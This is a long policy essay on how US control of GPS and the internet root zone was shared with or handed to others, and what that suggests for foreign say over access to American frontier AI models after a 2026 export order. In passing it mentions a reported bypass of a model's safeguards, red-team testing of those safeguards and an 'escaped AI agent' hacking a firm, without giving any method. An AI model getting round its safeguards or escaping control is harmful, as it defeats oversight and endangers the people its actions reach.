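Washington could pressure Swift, a European company, but did not control it. The US government did control two other systems that most of the world relied on, the Global Positioning System (GPS) and the master list of internet names, and no foreign government had a vote on either. Washington kept control of GPS, and Europe spent about €10 billion on its own navigation satellites. Washington gave up its role in overseeing the list of names in 2016.

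### How the Pentagon degraded GPS

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their positions. A receiver calculates its location from the time that signals from at least four satellites take to reach it. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 300 nanoseconds makes the measured distance wrong by about 90 metres. Through the 1990s the US military, which ran the system, deliberately added errors of this kind to the civilian signal. Military receivers removed the errors, but civilians could count on an accuracy of about 100 metres.

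The military hoped that this practice, called selective availability, would stop enemies from using GPS to aim strikes at the United States, according to Nextgov's *Clinton lifts GPS blinders* (2000). It also made GPS less accurate for foreign civilians, such as trawler crews and lorry drivers, and their governments had no say in it. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the error for ships near American coasts.

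President Clinton ended the degrading of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), he told civilians that their positions would be up to ten times more accurate. The Pentagon no longer thought the degrading necessary, Nextgov reported, and by then it could deny the civilian signal in a single region instead. The European Commission was already planning a competitor, but competition was probably not the main reason for the change, because Clinton had promised it in 1996, two years before the Commission published its first strategy.

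In 2007 the US government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. *Selective Availability*, a US government page, describes this as making the 2000 policy permanent. A later president could break a promise not to use the feature, but could not turn it on in satellites that lack it. By contrast, when the Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic's models, it kept the power to reimpose the order.

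GPS users also have some protection against selective cut-offs, because satellites broadcast to everyone below them without identifying receivers. The US government could not deny the civilian signal to one haulage company in Lyon without denying it to everyone nearby, whereas Anthropic can close one firm's Claude account without closing others.

### Europe's case for Galileo

The Commission presented its strategy in January 1998 and followed it with a second paper in February 1999, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to SEC(2004)640* (2004). The Commission wanted a civilian system, Galileo, that would work alongside GPS but not depend on it.

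Its reasons were partly military and partly commercial. In a note reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the Commission's transport department warned that without Galileo all navigation would fall under an American monopoly within 10 or 20 years. It cited an American company in the defence market that would sell the processors for secure receivers only as part of complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. The Pentagon said it could not intervene.

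The Pentagon had its own objection to Galileo. Besides a free signal, Europe planned an encrypted one for police and other government users, on frequencies that the United States wanted for a new military GPS signal called the M-code. The United States wanted to be able to jam every other navigation signal in a war zone while its own troops kept using GPS. If Galileo's encrypted signal shared the M-code's frequencies, jamming it would also jam the M-code. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, asked NATO defence ministers in December 2001 to keep Galileo out of the M-code's spectrum, according to SpaceDaily's *US Warns EU Above Galileos Possible Military Conflicts*.

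The Commission answered that no country owned the frequencies and that international rules let Galileo share them as long as it did not disturb GPS. It added that encryption and the vetting of users would keep enemies from using the service. This was a good legal argument, but the Pentagon wanted to be able to jam the signal even if those precautions failed. The Commission suspected that the United States mainly wanted to protect its monopoly on secure navigation.

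Wolfowitz had asked the defence ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues, who met on 7 December and failed to agree on Galileo. Nobody has established that his letter caused the failure, since the transport ministers also had doubts about the cost. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* put the cost at €3.4 billion and quoted the French president, Jacques Chirac, warning that Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such projects.

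In January 2002 the Commission complained that the Americans were avoiding further talks until they knew whether Galileo would go ahead. EU transport ministers approved the project that March. Hansard (2002) records that the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, discussed Galileo with his British counterpart at a NATO meeting in June. The negotiations resumed, and the aviation journalist Wastnage reported that Commission sources expected both sides to shift their frequencies slightly.

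### The 2004 agreement

The United States and Europe signed an agreement at Dromoland Castle in Ireland on 26 June 2004. The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) specifies signals that share a band but concentrate their energy in different parts of it. Galileo's open signal peaks about 1 MHz either side of the centre, the American military's M-code about 10 MHz and Galileo's encrypted signal about 15 MHz. American forces could therefore jam Galileo over a battlefield with little harm to their own signal. Europe kept its encrypted service but accepted that it might fail where the United States was fighting.

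European governments also gained rights as users of GPS. Both sides promised not to "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, except in areas of military operations. They also promised not to restrict access to their open signals except for national security. Each must consult the other before imposing licensing requirements or technical standards on civilian navigation services. If one side wants to change its signals, the other has three months to raise concerns about security or interference, and the two must then hold talks.

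The duty to consult is representation in the strict sense, and unlike the promise of open access, it has no exception for national security. If a similar clause had covered AI models in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to consult the EU before requiring licences for Claude Fable 5, though it could still have required them. The navigation agreement leaves disputes to consultation and has no arbitrators of its own, whereas the 1995 nuclear agreement sends some questions to arbitration. Either side can withdraw from the navigation agreement with a year's notice.

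The agreement's criteria for deciding whether a signal threatens security are classified, but European governments that have security agreements with the United States can read them. Commission staff with clearances could see one of the three documents on more limited terms. Both sides must consent to any change in the criteria. So Washington has shared classified reasoning with allies when it wanted something from them, though it is not known to have done so over Fable.

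### The price and the wait

| Step | Date | Years since the 1999 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's second paper | February 1999 | 0 |
| EU ministers approve the project | March 2002 | 3 |
| Agreement with the United States | June 2004 | 5 |
| First test satellite | December 2005 | 7 |
| First services to the public | December 2016 | 18 |

In 2002 the European Commission expected Galileo to start operations in 2008, with a private company running it. The plan for a private partner collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took over the cost. The EU set aside €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for 2014 to 2020, including a smaller system that improves GPS signals. The total was roughly three times the original estimate, or a little over €20 for each EU resident.

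Europe had bargaining power over satellite navigation twelve years before its own service, Galileo, began. Washington took the project seriously because Europe had the engineers to build it and a deadline to meet. European countries had applied for the frequencies in February 2001 and would have lost them without a satellite in orbit within five years. The test satellite launched about six weeks before the deadline.

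Galileo and GPS now serve as backups for each other. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, phones and cars that used both systems carried on with GPS. But countries that jointly own an alternative to a US system can also shut out one of the owners. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, but after it voted to leave the EU, the remaining members would not give it full access to the encrypted service.

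The United States negotiated over Galileo because the European signal could disrupt an American military plan. A European AI model would give Europe similar bargaining power only if it also worried American officials, for example by matching Mythos at hacking. Keeping such a model up to date would cost far more than maintaining satellites, since a satellite can work for more than a decade, while a frontier model may lose its lead within months.

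### The root zone

When someone in Mumbai types the Lyon firm's .fr web address, her internet provider has to find the machine that holds the site. It asks a root server where to look for .fr, and the reply sends it to the French registry, which directs it further. All the root servers use the same file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain (.fr, .com, .ru and about 1,400 others) with the addresses of its servers. If someone deleted .fr from the file, stored copies of the entry would expire within about two days, and most of the world could then no longer reach .fr sites by name.

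The US government, which had funded the early internet, turned in 1998 to a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to manage names and addresses. A registry that wanted to change its entry in the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains, applied to ICANN, which checked the request. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, then authorised the change, and the American company Verisign edited the file. NTIA called its role "procedural". No country is known to have lost its domain because of a dispute with the US government, but the approval step gave American officials a chance to refuse changes.

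The Snowden disclosures of 2013 made this arrangement harder to defend. That October the heads of ICANN and the internet's main technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalisation of ICANN's work, and Brazil arranged an international conference for the following April. NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its role. *U.S. Plans to Relinquish IANA Contract in 2015* (2014), a post by the Internet Commerce Association, a trade body, linked the announcement to the events that began in Montevideo. NTIA presented the move as the last phase of a privatisation planned since 1997. The American government had called its role temporary in 1998 but had shown little hurry to give it up until 2014.

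NTIA asked ICANN to draw up a plan with the technical bodies, registries and other users. The plan had to have broad support and keep the system stable and the internet open. NTIA also ruled out any successor led by governments. Members of Congress insisted on this too, in statements collected by ICANN (2014). Hamadoun Touré, head of the UN's telecommunications agency, welcomed the move towards governance free from regulation by any one government, according to CircleID (2014), although NTIA's condition kept his own agency from taking over.

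The users' plan took about two years. Some Republican senators opposed the handover, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016. A subsidiary of ICANN now looks after the list.

ICANN remains under American law and the jurisdiction of American courts. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) requires it to maintain the subsidiary as a Californian non-profit. An "Empowered Community", made up of registries, technical bodies, governments and representatives of individual users, could block a change to that form. Victims of Iranian-supported attacks asked an American court to seize .ir as Iranian property, but an appeals court refused in August 2016 because a seizure would harm others who relied on the system.

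### Advice from governments

Governments take part in ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which advises the board on public policy and has a non-voting representative on the board. Nigeria and Indonesia are both members, but they have no forum where the US government must answer them about AI models.

The board must take the committee's advice into account and give reasons if it plans to act against it. Since 2016, the board has needed the votes of 60% of its members to reject consensus advice, meaning advice to which no government has formally objected. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) proposed this threshold. After such a rejection, the board and the committee must try in good faith to find a solution acceptable to both. If they fail, the board can go ahead but must explain its decision again.

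A single government can therefore deprive advice of its special status by objecting. The trade site BTW Media argues that the procedure still influences decisions that never reach a vote, because directors may drop a proposal to avoid months of negotiation and a difficult vote. It adds that governments defeated at ICANN can still regulate registries at home.

In March 2011, after talks with the committee had failed, the board approved .xxx, a domain for pornography, by nine votes to three with four abstentions. Today, rejecting the committee's consensus advice would take ten of the sixteen votes, one more than .xxx received. In 2014 the board followed the committee's advice and refused .amazon to the American retailer, after objections from countries in the Amazon region. An independent panel later found that the board had deferred to governments without judging the merits for itself, and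 Amazon eventually got the domain.

If Anthropic had such a committee, the French government could have advised the company in April 2026 to admit European banks to Project Glasswing, and Anthropic would have had to reply with reasons. Such advice could not have lifted the Commerce Department's June order.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of sites using them, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov 2022). He argued that this would stop propaganda and send users to reliable information elsewhere.

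ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. Marby (2022) described ICANN as an independent technical organisation, and Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* quotes him as saying it has "no sanction-levying authority". Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, explained to ICANN's members that its work on a country's domain is mainly to check requests that come from within that country. ICANN's bylaws also forbid it to single out any party without "substantial and reasonable cause".

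The refusal is good evidence that ICANN will resist public sympathy, which that week was overwhelmingly with Ukraine. It is weaker evidence of ICANN's independence from Washington. Fedorov had no legal power over ICANN of the kind the EU had over Swift, and American officials did not order ICANN to remove the domains. In April the US Treasury even issued a licence allowing certain internet services for Russia, including domain registration, to continue. Nobody knows what ICANN would do if an American president ordered it to delete a country from the root zone.

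### Why Washington could let go

The US government earned nothing from the root zone, which ICANN managed for it free of charge. The government kept a more valuable asset, its agreement with Verisign about .com, which caps what Verisign may charge for each of more than 150 million names. Frontier models earn their makers billions of dollars, so handing over control of them would face much stronger commercial opposition.

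Revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington has kept GPS even though it is free to users. GPS also guides weapons, unlike a list of domain names. The Pentagon stopped degrading the civilian signal once it had another way to deny it to enemies, but it kept the satellites. American officials see the hacking abilities of models like Mythos as a military risk, which makes frontier AI more like GPS than like internet names.

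The US government would also have found it hard to exploit its control of the root zone. The root zone is a public file, small enough for anyone to copy, and it is useful only because everyone relies on the same version. If Washington had deleted .fr in a dispute, French internet providers could have loaded an older copy, and other countries might have followed them. By contrast, a closed AI model's parameters are secret, and cutting off France would not make the model less useful to an American bank.

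By 2014, the bodies that wrote the internet's technical standards and distributed its addresses had also worked together for many years and were able to take over. Their work was mostly coordination, such as making sure that two registries did not claim the same name. By contrast, competing companies run the leading AI models, and testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute depend on those companies' consent. A standards body could take over some shared tasks, such as agreeing how to report a dangerous fault, but it would have no servers to run Claude.

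Many American politicians feared that the UN would take control of internet names if Washington kept overseeing them for too long. Handing oversight to ICANN's users made that less likely. Foreign governments cannot make a comparable threat over AI models, because no other body could take control of them.

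## Proposals for a formal say, and the arguments over them

Nigeria can sit on ICANN's advisory committee and expect a reasoned answer on questions about internet names, even though it has no rival system to use as leverage. Several philosophers and lawyers think people should have a similar right whenever a foreign decision seriously affects them. They disagree about how large a say outsiders should get, and most of them wrote before frontier models existed.

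### Arguments for including outsiders

The broadest argument rests on the all-affected principle from democratic theory. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces it to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all. Its best-known modern wording comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government.

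The philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle furthest, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who votes. Goodin therefore wanted to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everyone in the world, voting through representatives. On this view, the staff of the Lyon firm should have had a small share in the decision to withdraw Claude Fable 5. Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) argues that even an ideal democracy should restrict what voters may decide, though not who may vote.

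Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available but had odd results, since people with more at stake might deserve more votes and the electorate would change from one issue to the next. He mentioned a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Fung and Gray reply that some of these oddities may be advantages when problems cross borders.

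The June 2026 order is a harder case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to keep the models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, so the order affected those services about as directly as anyone. A principle that gives a say based only on whether someone is affected cannot easily exclude them. Goodin could answer that they would be a tiny minority of the world's voters, but that would reassure few governments.

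Fung and Gray also describe weaker forms of influence, such as a right to speak or a duty on the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders. Someone who rejects the principle as a basis for voting could still use it as what Fung and Gray call a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms the important interests of people who had no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate.

The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti starts from states and asks less of them. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compares a modern state to a family with a small flat in a crowded high-rise and no other building to move to. In a summary for a law blog, *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he argues that governments have obligations to everyone their policies affect, because all people have equal moral worth and because each state keeps for itself part of an earth that belongs to everyone.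 Governments may put their own citizens first, but at a minimum they must let foreigners be heard, consider their interests, and accommodate those interests when doing so requires no sacrifice. In a catastrophe, they may have to make some sacrifice.

Under Benvenisti's test, Britain's AI Security Institute had a strong claim to keep its access in June, because exempting it would have placed almost no burden on the United States. Its identity was not in doubt, and it had already spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards. Exempting the Lyon firm would have been a greater burden, because Anthropic had no quick way to verify ordinary customers, so the firm had a claim only to a hearing.

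Benvenisti believes such duties already exist in parts of international law, such as the right to sail through another state's straits. According to the abstract of his essay in ILReports' *Benvenisti* (2026), he found new support when the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 opinion on climate change. But the court was discussing duties to future generations and its opinion was advisory, so the phrase would be of little use to a foreign government or firm challenging the US Commerce Department.

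A third group of scholars worked on procedures. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) observed that officials were increasingly regulating people in other countries without answering to them. They used the term global administrative law for the rules and practices that make such officials accountable, chiefly by requiring openness, participation, reasoned decisions and effective review. Their definition covers a national regulator only when it operates with reference to an international regime. BIS does so when it enforces control lists agreed with other countries, but in June it acted under US law alone.

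A dispute over shrimp shows that this kind of law can win foreign exporters a fairer process without removing the rule they object to. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles to its satisfaction, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's appeals body objected that countries seeking approval had no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. American officials had also given some countries three years to adapt but the complainants only about four months. The United States improved its procedure, kept the ban, and won when Malaysia complained again in 2001.

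A similar complaint about Claude would run into trade law's national security exception. In December 2019, the appeals body also lost the judges it needed to hear cases.

### Objections and replies

Lutnick answers to a president whom Americans elected, and many American voters would be angry if he delayed protecting them to hear from a firm in Lyon, which has no vote. But a right to be heard is not a veto, and Benvenisti expressly allows governments to favour their own citizens. American users had no hearing in June either, because Congress exempted export control from the ordinary procedures for everyone. If Congress created a procedure, it would probably protect American customers first.

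Another version of this objection is that foreigners can already lobby Washington. Benvenisti's article cites work by the legal scholar David Schneiderman, who assessed evidence that foreign companies influence governments as effectively as domestic ones and so need no special protection from judges. That may be true of ASML, but the Lyon firm has no lobbyist.

Speed is a more serious problem. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the June order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble that began with Amazon's report. If the flaw was as dangerous as officials believed, a week of consultation would have given attackers a week to use it. But officials can consult by telephone in minutes and hold a full hearing after the order. Haste also has drawbacks. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later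 regarded the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. British testers could perhaps have pointed this out on the Friday if officials had asked them.

Consultation may also leak the weakness that prompted it. If forty governments learned that Fable's safeguards had a hole and that Washington would act within hours, one careless official would be enough to start a search for the hole. Washington could warn that a model was about to be shut off without saying why, and share the details only with people who hold security clearances, as it did when it shared classified signal criteria with European governments over satellite navigation. But even a bare warning is a hint, so telling fewer governments is safer. The risk of a leak is a good reason to tell only a few close allies, but not to tell nobody. Countries with no other forum, such as Nigeria,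 would then probably be left out.

A rival could use the procedure to obstruct, as when a Chinese member of an international panel keeps asking for more evidence until it is too late for a decision to matter. The danger is greatest where every member must agree, and much smaller where members only advise and a deadline applies. BIS has invited comments on its chip rules from anyone, including Chinese companies, and has still issued the rules.

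It is less clear who would speak for a country's firms. The French government represents both the Lyon firm, which loses its best tool when Claude is cut off, and Mistral, which may gain customers. At the Evian summit, leaders argued mainly for banks and critical infrastructure, which is sensible but doesn't help firms that use Claude to check contracts. One solution is to let users file their own comments and appeals, alone or through a trade association. This would work for a list of approved users that officials revise every few months, but not for a cutoff on a Friday evening, when a government has someone on duty and an engineering firm doesn't.

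### Six designs

The least demanding proposal is to notify allies. Christakis criticised the administration for not consulting allies or at least notifying them, and the Emirates asked for much the same in July. A named contact in each allied government would be enough to start with. A government given an hour's warning, however, can do very little except pass it on.

A grace period would let existing users keep a model for a while after a restriction. The idea comes from older practice, such as the American nuclear law of 1978, which let fuel shipments to Europe continue under the old terms for up to two years while the two sides negotiated. If Lutnick had given existing users thirty days from 12 June, none of them would have lost access, because he lifted the order within that time. But an attacker with an account is an existing user too, so a grace period suits slower decisions, such as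 a company's removal of a country from its supported list. In an emergency it could cover only organisations that the company has already identified.

More people have argued for published criteria and a way to challenge decisions. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write "meaningful standards and a defined process". He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in the same month for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found too risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

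Martijn Rasser, who works on technology policy at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, offers the most detailed version. Congress would create a review agency, with CAISI, the government's existing AI testing body, as its technical core. The agency would examine each new model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim against what it already knew about the model, and could then impose a temporary remedy. It would have to publish unclassified findings and reach a written determination within 30 days. Courts could review its orders, which would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. A narrow bypass of a model's safeguards might require only a repair and closer monitoring, while a worse one could lead to restricted access.

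Rasser admits that CAISI could not do this today. It has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He also expects the objection that companies would capture the agency, and replies that the June order had little protection against capture either, since it began with a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary. His proposed court review is written with developers in mind. Foreign customers would gain predictability, but a French bank that officials kept off a list of approved users could appeal only if Congress added that right.

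A joint technical panel would include allied experts in the judgement. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum for testing at the G7 lunch in June. Rasser would expand an existing network of testing bodies from ten governments to include India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Members would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. He thinks allies would join because they use overwhelmingly American models, which they cannot inspect properly alone. But most allied testing bodies lack the necessary computing power, access to models and security-cleared staff. Britain's institute has the skill and a good deal of access, but the White House still interrupted its testing in September with a request to two companies.

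Treaty-assured supply would go further. OpenAI's Chris Lehane came closest to proposing it when he described common safety standards as a pathway to continued access. A treaty could include a duty to consult before suspending cooperation, as the 1995 nuclear agreement does. It could also follow the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which has published conditions under which a country that has lost its supply can draw on a reserve. A treaty would give the EU the firmest legal position of any design so far, but it would also be the hardest to get, because Washington needs Europe's cooperation less on models than it did on plutonium and navigation signals.

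The last design is to host the models on allied soil, run by a company outside American control. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have allowed something like this for companies based in the favoured places, and Microsoft's arrangement with SAP follows the same idea for office software. If Washington broke a treaty or a promise of notice, Europeans could only protest, whereas a model on a French company's machines would keep running. American officials would dislike the design for that reason, and model makers would fear theft.

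### What Congress has proposed

Three frontier-AI bills were under discussion in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

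Press accounts of these bills mention no right for foreign users or allied governments to a warning, a hearing or an appeal. The accounts may have missed a clause, and the revised FRONTIER Act still had no published text on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The provision most clearly relevant to people abroad is in the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If "third parties" included people abroad, a French company hacked by an escaped AI agent might be able to sue.

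An earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, did mention other countries. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released it in June with a title on research, development and international cooperation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that this title covered cooperation on AI governance and American leadership on standards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. The safety rules became the original FRONTIER Act, which Saxena says included duties to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside audits.

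The main dispute over the June draft was about its power to override state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought that this power made it harmful on balance. The dispute was about the say of California, which, unlike non-US governments, has members of Congress.

Two narrower bills name the officials who would be involved. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The State Department, where an allied embassy would normally complain, is not listed among those consulted.

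The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that a company could release the model if the government missed its deadline. Britain's institute could test the model during that period only if the company agreed.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises Amodei's later outline, which includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in companies. Neither account mentions foreign users or governments.

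Foreigners could still benefit indirectly from such laws. If Christakis is right, officials restricted access by nationality in June because export control was the only tool they could use immediately. With direct power over releases, they could order a fix or withdraw a model from everyone, in which case American customers would complain to their elected representatives. A court hearing for Anthropic would also delay the loss of access in Lyon, although nobody there would take part. But nothing reported about the bills would stop BIS from sending another letter.

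### The June order under three designs

Suppose each of three designs had been in force when Amazon reported its bypass, around Thursday 11 June by Rasser's account. The first is notice, under which Washington promises to telephone a contact in each G7 government and the European Commission as soon as it asks a company to withdraw a model. The second is Rasser's review agency. Under the third, a panel of testers from the ten governments in the existing network gets the evidence at once and reports within three days.

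If the reported ninety-minute ultimatum ended when the letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, the calls to allies would have gone out at about 3:50pm, or 9:50pm in Paris.

| Date | Notice to allies | Review agency | Joint panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Allies know nothing | Agency starts its 72-hour check and questions Anthropic | Testers in ten governments receive the method and try it |
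| Friday 12 June | Duty officers learn at 9:50pm Paris time that two models may go off, without the reason | Both models stay on, and customers know nothing | Testers give Washington a first opinion, and Lutnick can still send his letter |
| Sunday 14 June | Customers know only what Anthropic has announced | Check ends, and customers learn of any remedy | Panel tells member governments how serious the flaw is |
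| Monday 15 June, G7 summit opens | Leaders know that they had a warning | Leaders know the remedy and when written findings are due | Leaders have their own testers' assessment |
| Tuesday 30 June | Order ends, with no written findings | Findings may still be two weeks away | Testers have checked Anthropic's repair |

Notice would have changed little for most users. France's cybersecurity agency could have called a few hospitals and power companies before midnight, but the Lyon firm would still have found out from Anthropic's website. The British government could have made the best use of the ninety minutes by calling Lutnick to ask for an exemption for its testing institute, whose evaluation the order cut short.

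The review agency would have helped the Lyon firm most, provided the flaw was minor. Fable would have stayed available over the weekend, and if the agency had then found that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, it would probably have ordered a repair and left the model available. If the flaw was as bad as the government said, the agency would have left the flaw open for three more days, and the firm would have lost Fable on Sunday instead of Friday. The firm's staff would have been due to receive the reasons by about the middle of July. The order actually ended on 30 June, so the explanation could have arrived two weeks after the firm stopped needing it.

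The panel would have mattered most at Evian, where the delegates who raised trusted-partner status with Lutnick at Monday's dinner could have argued about the flaw itself, using an assessment from testers who had worked on Fable before its release. Kenya, a founding member of the network, would also have had the assessment. India, whose agencies were among those trying to get Mythos, would not, because it is not yet a member. It is one of the four countries that Rasser wants to add. Lutnick could have ignored the panel, but he would have been disagreeing with testers from nine other governments, not just Anthropic.
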